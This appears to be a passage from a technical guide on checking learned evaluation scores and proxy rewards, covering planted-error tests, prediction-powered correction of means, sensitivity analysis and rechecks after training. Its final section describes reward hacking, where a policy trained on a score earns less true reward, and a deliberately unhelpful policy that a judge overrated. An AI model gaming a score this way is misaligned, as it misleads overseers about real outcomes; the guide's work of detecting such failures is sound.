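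*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) describes a protocol for testing translation metrics with planted errors. It scores one human translation against another of the same text, then damages the first, for example by cutting it short, and scores it again. The metric fails the test if the score does not drop. The protocol uses two translations because a translation compared with itself would start with a perfect score, so almost any change would lower it, whether or not the change did harm. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) tests the opposite case with harmless changes, which should not lower the score.

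Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026), in *Information Satisfaction*, ran both kinds of test on scores for summaries of scientific papers. Scores based on word overlap fell with every irrelevant sentence the researchers added, as they should. But they also fell steadily when a language model made the summary wordier without adding information. BERTScore, which compares embeddings, failed both tests. These results are rank correlations, so a tiny but steady fall counts as much as a large one. A developer should also check that planted errors lower the score much more than harmless changes do.

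For a robot, someone could demonstrate an unusual method, such as picking up the ball from the far side, and confirm that it works. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) proposes an improved error score for robots but concedes that it can misjudge policies that succeed in ways the demonstrations do not show.

A policy that never moves the arm would be a good known failure to include on purpose when testing the score. Many of Cowling's demonstrations began with a pause, during which the right action was to hold still, so a stuck policy had a low error there. When Cowling cut the pauses from the training data, success rose from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70, although the error was slightly worse. Cowling suggests showing each policy the opening frames and checking whether it would move the arm within a second.

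Planted cases only cover problems that somebody has thought of. If the developer trained the score on corrupted expert solutions, the planted errors should be of a different kind from those in training.

### Correcting an average with a small measured sample

Even a biased score can help to estimate a system's average outcome. Suppose scores and outcomes both run from 0 to 1, and 1,000 of the system's behaviours have an average score of 0.80. The developer measures the outcomes of another 50 behaviours, chosen at random from the same source. These 50 average 0.78 on the score but only 0.60 in outcome, so the score is 0.18 too high on average. The corrected mean is

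0.80 − (0.78 − 0.60) = 0.62

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea into a general method and traces the formula for averages back to survey sampling. The method resembles the regression correction for matching, but it uses errors from the system's own behaviour, including its failures, so it works even if the demonstrations are all perfect or do not cover what the system does.

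The developer could simply report the 0.60, but an average of 50 outcomes is noisy. The 95% margin of error for the corrected mean is

1.96 × √(variance of (score − outcome) / 50 + variance of score / 1,000)

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.3 for outcomes and 0.2 for scores. The 50 outcomes alone give a margin of error of 0.08. Using the scores as well reduces it to 0.05 if the correlation between scores and outcomes is 0.8, but raises it to 0.09 if the correlation is 0.2. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) also shows that the method does not always gain precision. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) summarises a later version, PPI++, which adjusts how much the scores contribute.

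Because the 50 are sampled at random, their error can stand for the error in the 1,000, without any assumption about how the score works. Suppose the score is 0.05 too high for easy tasks and 0.31 too high for hard ones, and half the tasks are of each kind. A developer who measured only easy tasks would correct for an error of only 0.05 and get a mean of about 0.75. The developer can deliberately measure more of the hard tasks if each task's chance of selection is known and each measurement is weighted by one over that chance. But if a bad outcome makes a measurement less likely, for example because crashes destroy the recordings, Song and colleagues show that even the average of the measured outcomes is biased. They also warn against using the same measurements to build the score and to correct it, since the errors then look too small.

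Subtracting the average error from every score corrects the mean but not the individual scores. Suppose one behaviour has a score of 0.90 and an outcome of 0.40, and another has a score of 0.70 and an outcome of 0.84. The scores exceed the outcomes by 0.18 on average, so subtracting 0.18 from both gives the right mean. But the corrected scores are 0.72 and 0.52, so the worse behaviour still ranks first, and a policy trained on these scores would still learn to prefer it.

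### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

Unrecorded factors don't bias the corrected mean, because the measured outcomes already include their effects. These factors still matter in training, which pushes the policy closer to the demonstrations. That helps only if closeness itself improves the outcome, and a plot of outcomes against resemblance scores can't show that it does, because something unmeasured may affect both.

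Rosenbaum's sensitivity analysis, which *A First Course in Causal Inference* explains, measures how strong such a factor would have to be. The developer pairs runs that faced similar situations but differed in how closely they followed the demonstrations. Suppose the closer run had the better outcome in 16 of 20 pairs. If closeness made no difference and there were no hidden factor, each pair would be like a coin toss, and the probability of 16 or more would be 0.6%.

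But perhaps nobody recorded visibility, and clear air both keeps a car close to the expert's path and prevents accidents. Let Γ (gamma) be the most that unrecorded factors such as visibility can multiply the odds that a particular run in a pair is the closer one. Then, even if closeness has no effect on the outcome, the probability that the run with the better outcome is the closer one can be as high as Γ/(1 + Γ).

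| Γ | Greatest probability in each pair | Probability of 16 or more out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.6% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 67% | 15% |

By the usual 5% standard, a hidden factor that multiplies the odds by about 1.5 is enough to overturn the conclusion. In the textbook's example, matched data on a job training programme, the threshold is only 1.23. More pairs raise this threshold, but only up to a point. If the closer run did better in 160 of 200 pairs, the threshold would be about 3. It cannot exceed 4 while the share stays at 80%, because a hidden factor that multiplies the odds by 4 (Γ = 4) would produce that share by itself.

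The analysis does not show whether such a factor exists, so the developer has to judge whether visibility could plausibly change the odds that much. Comparing several untreated groups with each other may give a hint, as Stuart describes. If two experts' runs match on every recorded feature but differ in average outcome, something unrecorded probably affects the outcome.

### After training on the score

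Training a policy on a score changes its behaviour, so earlier checks of the score against outcomes may no longer hold. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the term *reward hacking* for cases where the trained policy earns less true reward than the starting policy did. In its traffic example, higher average speed went with shorter commutes in typical human driving, but a policy trained to raise average speed earned less true reward than the human drivers.

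The developer therefore has to use new runs from the trained model to repeat every check that used the system's own behaviour: the comparison of features, the plot, the random measured sample and the sensitivity analysis. The check that leaves out a demonstrator uses only the score and the demonstrations, so its result still holds if neither has changed. The old planted cases will also score the same as before, but the developer should add new ones based on the trained model's highest-scoring outputs, such as critiques that repeat a point. If the score is a discriminator that trains alongside the model, the developer has to repeat all the checks.

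In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) show how a small new sample can reveal when a score is wrong. They used a language model to score answers to 4,961 chatbot prompts, then adjusted its scores to agree with GPT-5's ratings of one policy's answers, which served as the measured outcomes. The adjusted scores were right on average for three other policies but 0.31 too high for a fifth, which gave deliberately unhelpful answers. All the policies answered the same prompts, so only measuring outcomes for the fifth policy's answers could reveal the problem.

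Landesberg and Narayan point out that a score can pass this test and still be wrong for particular groups of answers if the errors cancel. They suggest sorting the answers into ten bands by score and checking the average error in each. After training, the highest-scoring band needs the most careful check, because training pushes the model's behaviour towards it. A developer who measures extra cases in that band must weight them to account for the oversampling or leave them out of the corrected mean, because they are not a random sample of all the answers.
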